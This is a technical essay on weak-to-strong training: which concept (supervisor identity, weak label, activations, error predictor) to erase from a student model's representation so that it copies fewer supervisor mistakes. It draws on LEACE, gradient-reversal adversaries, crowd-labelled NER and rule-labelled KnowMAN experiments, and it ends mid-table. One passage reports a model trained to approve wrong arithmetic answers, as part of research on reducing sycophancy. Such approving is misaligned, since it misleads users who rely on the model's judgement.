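# Choosing which concept to erase when training a student on a weak supervisor's labels

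## Weak supervisors, their errors, and what erasing a concept means

Weak-to-strong training trains a machine learning model, called the student, on plentiful labels from a less capable source, such as a smaller model, a crowd of hurried annotators or a handwritten rule. Researchers study it mostly as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge. It also describes much of current practice, because gold labels, which can be trusted as correct, are scarce and expensive in most fields.

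The student may learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the truth. One possible remedy is concept erasure, which changes the student's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes for each input) so that predictors can no longer recover a chosen variable from it. If that variable carries the supervisor's mistakes and little else, erasing it should leave the student with what is true. However, the right variable to erase is less clear. The candidates are the supervisor's identity, its answer, its inner activations and a learned guess at where it goes wrong. They differ in the data they require and in how much correct knowledge erasing them removes along with the mistakes.

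### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard version of the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They took a small language model already trained on general text and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the gold labels of one half of a dataset. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled the other half, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on gold labels. That copy's accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

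The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is a performance score, usually accuracy, measured against gold labels on test questions. A student that does as well as the gold-trained copy scores 1. The research group EleutherAI points out in its write-up of a replication that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0. So success depends on the student being somewhat bad at predicting the weak labels, which is the task it is trained to do.

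In the 2023 experiments, students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but students recovered only roughly 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The score was positive on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ.

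Scores have since gone much higher in some cases. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, reached 0.97 after five days. The agents' best method scored 0.94 when the team applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on coding. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds that one of the top methods gained only half a point at production scale, which is within the noise. So the gap can be nearly closed, but the methods that do so may be fitted to one dataset.

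### Which mistakes the student copies

For example, a supervisor might label 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes", and be right on 80% of each class.

| | Weak label "yes" | Weak label "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly "yes" | 400 | 100 |
| Truly "no" | 100 | 400 |

The supervisor is right on 800 questions and wrong on 200. Let *a* be the share of the 800 on which the student agrees with it, and *e* the share of the 200. With only two possible answers, agreeing on one of the 200 means being wrong. Therefore:

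student accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *e*)

student-supervisor agreement = 0.8*a* + 0.2*e*

Suppose *a* is 95% and *e* is 60%. The student is right on 760 + 80 = 840 questions and agrees with its supervisor on 760 + 120 = 880. If the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR is (84 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.4.

The supervisor's correct answers can account for at most 80% agreement, so any agreement above that must come from copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that when they trained students on weak labels without any correction, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, across all their tasks and model sizes.

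They then measured agreement on the language tasks separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. They also tested a confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers even where these contradict the weak label. It lowered agreement mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a handful of settings, the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it had learned from.

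This is encouraging for erasure because it suggests that *e* can fall considerably without *a* falling by the same amount. But in the running example, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so an erasure that loses 1% of the student's 800 shared correct answers has to prevent 4% of the 200 errors it could copy just to offset that loss. The ratio is higher with a better supervisor.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) gives exact figures for a split of this kind. Goel and colleagues trained students on weak labels for 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the same language tasks, then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and a gold-trained copy of the strong model were right. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the gold-trained copy got right. On the other 28% or so, it repeated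 a mistake it had the capacity to avoid. The student was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained copy got wrong. It could only have learned those answers from the supervisor, so an erasure aimed at the supervisor puts them at risk too. On average, the supervisor scored 4.1 points above the untrained student, the trained student 7.4 and the gold-trained copy 11.2. Those averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

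Students copy some supervisor errors much more easily than others. Burns and colleagues compared supervisors with the same error rate but different kinds of error. When they flipped gold labels at random, the flips had no pattern for the student to learn, and it became much more accurate than its labels. When they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its answers, the student improved on it very little. In the most extreme case, they added the weak label to the question itself, as a sentence stating an opinion about the answer. Average PGR fell to 0.002, against around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was still only 0.046, against around 0.8 on the original tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly argues from theory that a student inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and may filter out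 the rest.

This is probably the best argument for trying erasure. If students copy a weak label that they can easily read off, they might copy less when they cannot read it off. But the experiment only added a signal and did not test whether removing one has the opposite effect. An ordinary run also has no added sentence to remove, so the student has to infer the supervisor's habits from the inputs.

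Some of the copying starts only later in training, so an erasure fitted to the untrained student may miss it. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment, which requires gold labels to find, improved PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues also warn that their students had never specifically learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Copying could then be a bigger problem than in these experiments.

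### Erasing a concept with a formula

Erasing a concept requires a test for whether it is gone. The standard test, linear guardedness, concerns linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. Let X be the student's representation of a randomly drawn input and Z the concept, for instance 1 when the weak label is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". X linearly guards Z when no linear predictor of Z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The definition covers all convex losses, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers.

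Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this condition is equivalent to two others that are easy to check:

- the mean of X is the same in every class of Z;
- every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

Equal class means imply guardedness. A linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. With a convex loss, replacing the scores in a class by their average never raises the average loss (Jensen's inequality). The predictor therefore does no better than it would if every input sat at its class mean. If the class means are equal, that amounts to a constant guess. For a yes/no concept, the covariance of a coordinate with Z equals the probability that Z is 1, multiplied by the difference between that coordinate's mean when Z is 1 and its overall mean, so the covariance is zero exactly when that difference is zero.

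Many transformations would achieve this. Replacing every representation by the same vector would do, at the price of all the student's knowledge. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear-plus-constant transformation that reaches guardedness with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the mean representation, and W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. W rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, and W⁺ undoes this. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with Z after whitening. The method centres and whitens the representation, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it from the representation.

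Erasing a yes/no concept removes one dimension. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the concept behind. The formula also covers concepts that are continuous or consist of many numbers if the guarantee is limited to squared error, though the number of dimensions removed can then grow with the size of the concept. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) showed that a popular shortcut, subtracting from each representation its component along the difference between two class means, is equivalent to LEACE when the data are already centred and white, which is rarely true of real representations.

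The running example is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that the student's representation has two coordinates: *t*, which is +1 when the true answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and *w*, which records the weak label in the same way. Their covariance is (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6. To erase the weak label, LEACE removes *w* altogether and replaces *t* by *t* − 0.6*w*. The remaining coordinate takes four values:

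- 0.4 on the 400 questions where the supervisor rightly said "yes";
- 1.6 on the 100 where it wrongly said "no";
- −1.6 on the 100 where it wrongly said "yes";
- −0.4 on the 400 where it rightly said "no".

Among the questions with the weak label "yes", the mean coordinate is (400 × 0.4 − 100 × 1.6) / 500 = 0. The mean is also 0 among the other questions, so the weak label is linearly guarded. But the sign of the coordinate still gives the true answer to all 1,000 questions, so the erasure has destroyed no correct knowledge.

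If the student represents only *t*, without the second coordinate, the covariance with the weak label is still 0.6, but LEACE deletes the only dimension and the student can only guess. Both students are much simpler than real ones, since a real representation has hundreds or thousands of noisy coordinates and presumably falls somewhere between them. Still, they show that the damage depends on what else the representation contains, so it can't be predicted from the choice of concept alone.

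### What linear erasure leaves behind

In the two-coordinate case, erasure does not fully remove the weak label. The label was "yes" whenever the remaining value is 0.4 or −1.6, and "no" whenever it is 1.6 or −0.4, so a predictor that can combine the value's sign and size recovers the label without error. Linear erasure generally leaves nonlinear traces like this, and most of a neural network is nonlinear.

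The guarantee also covers average scores, not decisions. A student that answers by the sign of the coordinate says "yes" to 80% of the questions the supervisor labelled "yes" and to 20% of the rest, because those are the shares whose true answer is "yes". Its answers still vary with the weak label, even though its average score does not.

A test on real data supports this. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap between women and men in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the linear profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

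This is a serious concern for a student learning from weak labels. Its training loss falls whenever it predicts the supervisor better, so training favours any nonlinear route back to the erased concept. A partial answer is what Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn and fits each eraser on the output of the layers already treated. They leave open whether a network trained under this constraint would encode the concept nonlinearly, and they conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

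### Erasing a concept with an adversary

The main alternative works during training. An adversary, a second network, takes the student's representation as its input and learns to predict the concept from it. The student meanwhile learns its own task and, at the same time, learns to make the adversary fail. If T is the student's loss on the weak labels and A is the adversary's loss on the concept, the adversary adjusts its weights to lower A, while the layers that produce the representation adjust theirs to lower

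T − λA

where λ is a positive number that sets how much weight the erasure gets.

Gradient reversal is a convenient way to do both at once. A network learns by passing a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move, backwards from the loss through its layers. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the representation and the adversary. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The adversary receives the ordinary gradient, so it gets better at detecting the concept, while the layers below receive the reversed gradient, which changes their weights to make the concept harder to detect. Ideally, training settles where the adversary does no better than a constant guess.

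Unlike the closed formula, this method can act against nonlinear predictors, because the adversary can be a deep network, but it lacks the formula's guarantee. The result depends on λ, the adversary's size and how evenly the two networks improve during training. The adversary may also fail to predict the concept only because it is a poor predictor, so a sensible check is to freeze the finished student and train a new predictor of the concept from scratch. The method also doesn't try to keep the change small. Only T limits the change, and T treats the weak labels as correct even when they are wrong.

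### Four concepts one could erase

Both methods need a value of the concept for each training input, and this is where the candidates differ most in practice.

| Concept to erase | Raw data it is computed from | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor identity | A tag on each label saying which annotator, model or rule produced it | The same tag 1,000 times |
| Supervisor's predicted label | The weak labels themselves | 500 "yes", 500 "no" |
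| Weak model's activations | The weak model's internal numbers for each input, which requires access to the model | One vector per question |
| Learned predictor of supervisor error | Weak labels, plus gold labels for some of the inputs | 200 errors, visible only where a gold label exists |

Erasing the supervisor's identity tag requires several supervisors, because with only one the tag never varies. The predicted label is always available. Activations are available only when the supervisor is a neural network, not a person or a keyword rule. The error predictor is the only candidate that directly represents the supervisor's mistakes, but it's also the only one that requires gold labels.

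A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that compares these four on one weakly supervised student. Most work on weak-to-strong training changes the labels or the loss. EleutherAI tried altered losses and several ways of dropping or relabelling suspicious examples, with generally negative results. Wen and colleagues describe five agent-made methods in detail. These methods reweight, relabel, smooth, select or reorder the weak labels, and none erases a concept.

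The closest work to the fourth candidate filters the supervisor's labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's last hidden layer whether its answer was correct. They fitted it on gold labels from one multiple-choice benchmark, then used it to pick training examples from five others without further gold labels. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In five of eight pairings of supervisor and student, students trained on the selected examples were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on gold labels, and in one they were better. The predictor got worse when the task format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess puzzles. So supervisor error can be predictable enough to act on, at least within one kind of task.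 But discarding a doubtful label changes the student less than erasing a direction does, because it leaves the representation of every other input unchanged.

Some of the evidence on erasure itself has to come from the neighbouring fields of crowd labelling, medical imaging and removing known biases from image classifiers. In these fields, the variable to erase is often a person, a scanner or a background colour, and the student model is not always stronger than the source of its labels.

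## Erasing which annotator gave the label: Chinese entity recognition from crowd labels

In crowd labelling, many people each label part of a dataset and every label is tagged with who gave it, so it is a natural place to try erasing a supervisor's identity. In *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied named entity recognition, which means marking the names in a sentence and what kind each one is. They hired 43 undergraduates to mark the names of people and songs in sentences from a chatbot application, after fifteen minutes of instruction and 20 example sentences. Three students independently labelled each sentence, and 16,948 sentences remained after the team removed unusable ones. The students agreed moderately well, with an average kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For two smaller datasets from online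 shopping, 2,337 product titles and 2,300 search queries, five students marked brands, products and similar items, with two students labelling each title or query.

A small network learning from undergraduates differs from a large language model learning from a smaller one. But anyone who wants to erase the annotator's identity from a stronger student will face the same design problem.

### What the adversary has to work with

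The basic tagger is a recurrent network that reads the characters of a sentence in both directions, followed by a layer that picks the most likely sequence of tags. Yang and colleagues kept this recurrent network, which they call private, and added a second one, called common, that reads the same characters. The tagging layer uses the output of both. Only the common network feeds the adversary, a worker discriminator that is trained to predict which annotator labelled the sentence. A gradient-reversal layer between the two trains the common network to make that prediction harder. Despite its name, the private network is trained on all the annotators' labels. At test time the tagger uses both networks but not the discriminator.

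The discriminator also takes the annotator's own tags for the sentence as input. Yang and colleagues included them because the sentence alone is not enough to identify the worker. In the dialogue data, three people labelled each sentence, so a discriminator that had memorised who labelled what would still be right only a third of the time. If a team assigns sentences at random, a new sentence gives no information about who labelled it. The student's representation is then already independent of the annotator's identity, so linear guardedness holds before any erasure, and LEACE would remove only sampling noise.

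The discriminator can find clues to the annotator's identity only by combining the sentence with its tags. For example, if one annotator tags nicknames as people's names and another does not, either could have received a sentence containing a nickname, but an untagged nickname points to the second. To hide this clue, the common network has to stop representing that the word is a nickname. The reversed gradient therefore removes features that the annotators treat differently, whichever annotator is right. If nicknames do count as names, the common network has lost useful information, which the tagger can recover only through the private network.

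These clues are probably weak in any single label. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who all judged the same sentence pairs and explained each judgement. From one judgement and its explanation, classifiers identified the right annotator 42% to 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. Accuracy rose to 96% when the classifiers received averages over 50 judgements by the same person. An annotator's identity therefore shows mainly in habits repeated across many judgements, and a discriminator that gets one sentence at a time, without an explanation, has a weak signal to reverse.

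When annotators write the examples as well as label them, an adversary might not need the labels to identify the annotator. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found that models could recognise the most productive annotators in such datasets.

### The gains, and how much of them is erasure

Two experts wrote gold labels for 1,000 of the dialogue sentences and 400 from each shopping dataset. Yang and colleagues scored the taggers by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right (precision) with the share of true names found (recall).

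| Dataset | Gold sentences for tuning / testing | F1 without adversary | F1 with adversary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 300 / 700 | 84.91 | 85.99 | 1.08 |
| Product titles | 100 / 300 | 73.91 | 75.15 | 1.24 |
| Search queries | 100 / 300 | 69.15 | 71.53 | 2.38 |

The team trained without gold labels but used the tuning sentences to choose the settings and the best of up to 200 passes through the data.

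On dialogue, the whole gain came from recall, which rose from 79.97 to 82.70 while precision fell by about a point. Majority voting is a simpler way to cancel one person's mistakes, but the same tagger trained on voted labels scored 81.57, worse than with no correction. Yang and colleagues suggest that three votes were too few and that voting discards the disagreements that mark a sentence as difficult.

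It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the erasure. The adversarial tagger has two recurrent networks and the plain tagger has only one, and the team did not test the second network without the discriminator. They also did not report whether a newly trained discriminator could still identify the annotators.

Brain imaging shows why this last check matters. *Harmonisation* methods try to remove traces of the hospital or scanner from an image. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) reports that, after several such methods were applied, the scores of classifiers trained on the original scans to identify the site fell from 0.92 to between 0.33 and 0.45. That drop would normally count as success, but new classifiers trained on the processed scans identified the site with scores of 0.87 to 0.91. The one to two points in the Chinese experiment therefore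 combine the effect of a larger network with that of removing an unknown amount of information about the annotator.

### One supervisor, or two that share mistakes

With a single supervisor, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the annotator tag never varies, so erasing it does nothing. LEACE leaves the representation unchanged, and a discriminator with only one possible output is always right, so it produces no gradient to reverse.

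With several supervisors, the tag can carry only what differs between them. Suppose that supervisors A and B would each be wrong on 20% of 1,000 yes/no questions, with 15 points of that shared:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 750 | 50 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

If each question gets its label from A or B at random, about 200 labels are wrong, of which 150 are shared mistakes and 50 are mistakes only one supervisor makes. On the 900 questions where A and B agree, even a perfect discriminator can only guess which of them gave the label. On the 100 disputed questions, it can identify the supervisor with certainty. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed (450 + 100) / 1,000 = 55%. The reversed gradient carries no information about the 150 shared mistakes, so erasure can at best lower the error rate from 20% to 15%.

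Even this requires some knowledge of the task that the supervisors did not supply, because knowing which supervisor gave a label isn't enough to tell who is right on a disputed question. A student that guessed on all 100 would get about 50 right, as many as the labels did, and its error rate would stay at 20%. If both supervisors can label every question, a simpler option is to drop the 100 disputed ones. That leaves 750 correct labels out of 900, an error rate of 16.7%, without any adversary.

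Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, against 13% and 33% for random errors. More accurate models agreed more, even when they were from different companies. These rates measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they do not translate directly into the 15 points of the example. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on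 98.4%.

This is a reason for a team assembling weak supervisors to choose models that differ as much as possible. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also supports this choice, because it found that students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor. It also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so identity erasure may have less to remove in future.

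### Supervisors who differ in skill or subject

The example assumed that A and B were equally accurate. If each instead gives 100 labels, with A right on 95 and B on 60, then B gives 40 of the 45 wrong labels and A gives 95 of the 155 right ones. A discriminator that receives the label and can read the true answer from the student's representation can now guess A when the label is right and B when it is wrong, which identifies the supervisor correctly (95 + 40) / 200 = 67.5% of the time. Because the true answer helps identify the supervisor, the reversed gradient pushes the student to remove it from the representation.

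The problem is worst if B answers by tossing a coin, because B's labels are then unrelated to anything in the question. To give such a discriminator no help, the representation must be unrelated to A's labels too, which makes it nearly useless for the task. Training would not usually go that far, because the student's ordinary loss favors features that predict the labels. In the Chinese tagger, the private network also keeps what the common one loses. Still, a few careless annotators could do more harm with strong erasure than with none.

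Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, give a general result of this kind for medical scanners. They argue that if a predictor's representation is independent of the scanner, the predictor can be no more informative about the answer than the least informative scanner allows. Their proof needs a stronger condition than the one they state. The representation must be independent of the scanner among inputs with the same true answer, not just across all inputs. Otherwise, it could contain the right answer to a yes/no question for scans from a good scanner and a coin toss for scans from a bad one. With equal numbers of scans and balanced answers, it would be independent of the scanner overall and still be right 75% of the time. A discriminator that receives the label, as in the Chinese experiment, pushes towards this stronger condition, but with the weak label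 in place of the true answer.

Assigning supervisors by subject causes a different kind of damage. If A labels all the chemistry questions and B all the history questions, the question alone reveals who labelled it. This makes the adversary easy to train, but removing the labeller's identity also removes whatever distinguishes chemistry from history. Moyer and Golland point out that if an answer occurs at only one source, a predictor fully blind to the source cannot predict that answer accurately, because a correct prediction would reveal the source.

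There is some evidence on how serious this is. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained a network to predict people's age from brain scans in two datasets, each from its own scanner. They cut the training data so that the two age ranges overlapped by only ten years, then tested on people of all ages. The average errors in years were:

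| Training method | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 9.66 | 13.6 |
| Scanner erased on everyone | 4.20 | 4.29 |
| Scanner erased only on the shared age band | 3.93 | 4.04 |

Erasing the scanner therefore worked much better than no erasure, even though the scanner was closely tied to age, and restricting erasure to the overlap helped a little more. Dinsdale and colleagues expect that with no overlap, erasing the scanner would very probably remove information about age as well. With weak supervisors, the equivalent precaution would be to have each label some questions in the other's subject and apply the adversary only to those questions. This requires extra weak labels but no gold ones. The size of the benefit may not carry over, however, because a scanner alters the image itself, while a supervisor alters only the label.

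### Keeping the identity and changing it at test time

The opposite policy is to give the student the supervisor's identity as an input. The student can then learn each supervisor's habits separately, and the user chooses at test time whose answers it should predict. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, describes several such models, including Jury Learning, which predicts individual annotators' votes and lets the user choose which annotators make up the jury.

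In *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to entity recognition in 5,985 English news sentences with labels from 47 annotators. They treated every annotator's labels as correct for that annotator. Their network learns a vector for each annotator and uses it to generate a small set of extra weights inside BERT. Since none of the 47 is an expert, they used the average of all the vectors at test time. This gave an F1 of 77.95, against 74.36 for a similar tagger that ignored which annotator gave each label. With expert labels for 1% of the sentences, about 60, the network could learn a vector for the expert too, and F1 rose to 80.97. A tagger trained on those expert labels alone scored 72.35.

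Bad annotators also did less damage to the tagger that used annotator identity. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ten least accurate annotators, that tagger gained 0.3 points, while the one that ignored identity gained 2.4. We would expect this if the network attributes bad labels to the people who gave them. But as in the Chinese experiment, the design adds parameters as well as identity, and the team did not separate the two effects.

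It is hard to say whether erasure or conditioning works better, because the two teams used different datasets and underlying networks. Both compared their methods with earlier taggers by Nguyen and colleagues, which use annotator information in training and drop it, or set it to zero, at test time. The Chinese adversary beat that approach by between 0.7 and 2.3 points, and the averaged vector beat two versions of it by 1.2 and 1.4 points. Conditioning has the clear advantage that the student does not have to lose any information.

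An average supervisor still makes the mistakes that all the supervisors share. In the two-supervisor example, averaging A and B leaves the same 150 errors as perfect erasure. To make fewer errors, the student has to imitate a supervisor who never appeared in its training data. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to do this with written descriptions of the judge. Each training prompt describes who will judge the answer, and the deployment prompt describes a better judge than any in training.

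In their first experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on political writing from four standpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and named the standpoint in each prompt. They then asked the model for writing that an unbiased evaluator would judge. It was even-handed on 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% after training with shuffled ones. The result with shuffled descriptions shows that the description has to match the feedback. However, the model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method recovered less than half of the even-handedness lost by training on the biased data. The automatic grader also came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts.

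The second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward for its answers. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for approving a wrong answer depended on a "suggestibility level" stated in the prompt. Training used levels from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%. On average, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without the stated level. That average includes three runs out of nine in which the model kept its original tendency to agree.

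This is promising evidence that a student can follow a description beyond the range it trained on. It is weaker evidence about weak supervision, because the program calculated every reward from the true sum, which a weak supervisor could not do. Harris and colleagues themselves warn that the description of the judge may be wrong, and that the model may find a perfect judge implausible and keep answering for the real ones. They think describing how feedback falls short is easier than giving perfect feedback, but they remain unsure about the second problem.

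A model can also come to rely too heavily on a visible tag. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which a tag always marked the right option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without any tag, the models still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy, so an ordinary test would have missed the dependence. A supervisor's name is a much weaker hint than a mark on the answer. But the models relied on the tag more when it predicted the answer better, and a name may predict the answer quite well when supervisors work on different subjects. Jia and Wu recommend testing a model with its tags moved and removed while the question stays the same, and the same test would suit a student that conditions on its supervisor.

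## Erasing which labelling rule fired: the KnowMAN experiments

A labelling rule assigns a fixed label to every text that passes a short test. For example, a rule for YouTube comments might label any comment containing "subscribe" as spam. Rules are cheaper than even hurried annotators, and every label is automatically tagged with the rule that produced it. But a rule uses very little of the text, and the rule can be identified from the text. Every comment that the "subscribe" rule labels contains that word, whereas nothing in a randomly assigned sentence indicates which annotator labelled it. A student can therefore fit its training labels just by detecting the keyword, and it then copies the rule's mistakes.

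As in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) found that when a classifier was trained on randomly flipped gold labels, its confidence was a good guide to which labels were right. A classifier trained on keyword labels with the same error rates tended to be confident about any text containing the keyword.

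More pretraining can delay a student's drift towards the weak labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on weak labels that mostly came from rules. Versions pretrained on only one or ten million words fitted the weak labels faster than the gold ones. The standard version, pretrained on far more text, at first matched the gold labels more closely than the weak labels it was trained on, then moved towards the weak ones.

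### The network and its three tasks

März, Asgari and colleagues (2021), in *KnowMAN*, tried to reduce this dependence with an adversary. Their network has three parts:

- a feature extractor, which turns the text into a representation;
- a classifier, which predicts the weak label from the representation;
- a discriminator, which predicts from the same representation which rule produced the label.

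The extractor learns to minimize C − λD, the usual adversarial objective, where C is the classifier's loss and D is the discriminator's. The discriminator needs only the representation, because the text reveals which rule fired, whereas the one in the Chinese tagger also needed the annotator's tags. Setting λ to zero turns off the erasure without changing the rest of the network, which provides a comparison that the Chinese experiment lacked.

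März and colleagues ran the network with two encodings of the text. One was TF-IDF, a list of word counts that gives more weight to words that are rare in other documents. The other came from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, which they kept frozen while training new layers on top.

The KnowMAN experiments used three datasets that Sedova, Stephan and colleagues (2021) had put into a common format in *Knodle*. The tasks are to detect spam comments, to decide whether a news sentence describes two people as spouses, and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

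| Dataset | Rules | Training texts | Test texts | Average rules that fit a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10 | 1,586 | 250 | 1.63 |
| Spouse | 9 | 22,254 | 2,701 | 0.34 |
| IMDb reviews | 6,786 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 33.97 |

The last column shows that "which rule fired" often has no single answer. Sedova and colleagues point out that almost 70% of the spouse sentences match no rule, and that a majority vote then labels them at random. An average film review matches 34 rules, but the discriminator's loss uses only one of them.

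### Results with and without the erasure

Erasure improved the score on every dataset with both encodings:

| Dataset and score | Encoding | λ = 0 | With erasure | λ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, accuracy | TF-IDF | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Spam, accuracy | DistilBERT | 0.86 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Spouse, F1 | TF-IDF | 0.21 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Spouse, F1 | DistilBERT | 0.29 | 0.39 | 5 |
| IMDb, accuracy | TF-IDF | 0.75 | 0.77 | 4.9 |
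| IMDb, accuracy | DistilBERT | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1 |

The spam gains amount to about ten comments or fewer and are not statistically significant, and neither is the gain on IMDb with DistilBERT. The largest gain, on the spouse task with TF-IDF, is doubtful because the paper reports an F1 of 0.35 for that network, but the precision of 0.16 and recall of 0.72 it gives imply an F1 of about 0.26. At least one of the three figures is probably wrong.

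On the spouse task, erasure raised DistilBERT's precision from 0.18 to 0.27 but lowered its recall from 0.80 to 0.67. About 8% of the test sentences, or 216, describe spouses. These figures imply that the network found about 173 of them without erasure and wrongly reported nearly 790 other sentences. With erasure, it found about 145 and wrongly reported about 390. Losing about 28 correct answers to avoid roughly 400 false ones is a good trade for most purposes, but it depends on how one-sided the rules' mistakes were. Six of the nine rules vote for "spouse", a class that is rare in the data, so a network that relied less on them could avoid many false positives.

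On spam, fine-tuning all of DistilBERT on the weak labels gave an accuracy of 0.92, against 0.90 for KnowMAN with DistilBERT and 0.86 for the same system with λ at zero, which turns off erasure. Freezing the language model in KnowMAN probably lowered accuracy more than erasure raised it, although the 0.02 difference amounts to only five comments. On the other two datasets, plain fine-tuning did worse than KnowMAN, even when KnowMAN used no erasure.

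### Hiding the rule completely also hides the label

Completely erasing which rule fired also erases the weak label, because each rule always gives the same label. Suppose that "subscribe" and "check out" each label 100 comments as spam, that "song" and a rule for short comments each label 100 as legitimate, and that no comment fits two rules. If the representation contains no information about which rule fired, all four are equally likely for every comment. The chance that the weak label is "spam" is then 25% + 25% = 50%, whatever the comment contains, so the student can only guess.

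Linear erasure has the same effect. LEACE would give the comments matched by each of the four rules the same mean representation, so the means for spam and legitimate comments would be equal too. It would remove up to three dimensions, one that separates spam from legitimate comments and two that only separate rules that give the same label.

The weight λ lets a team stop short of this. Both losses are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so we can calculate them for ideal networks in the four-rule example:

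| What the representation reveals | C | D | C − λD at λ = 0.5 | C − λD at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule fired | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the weak label | 0 | 0.69 | −0.35 | −1.39 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | −2.08 |

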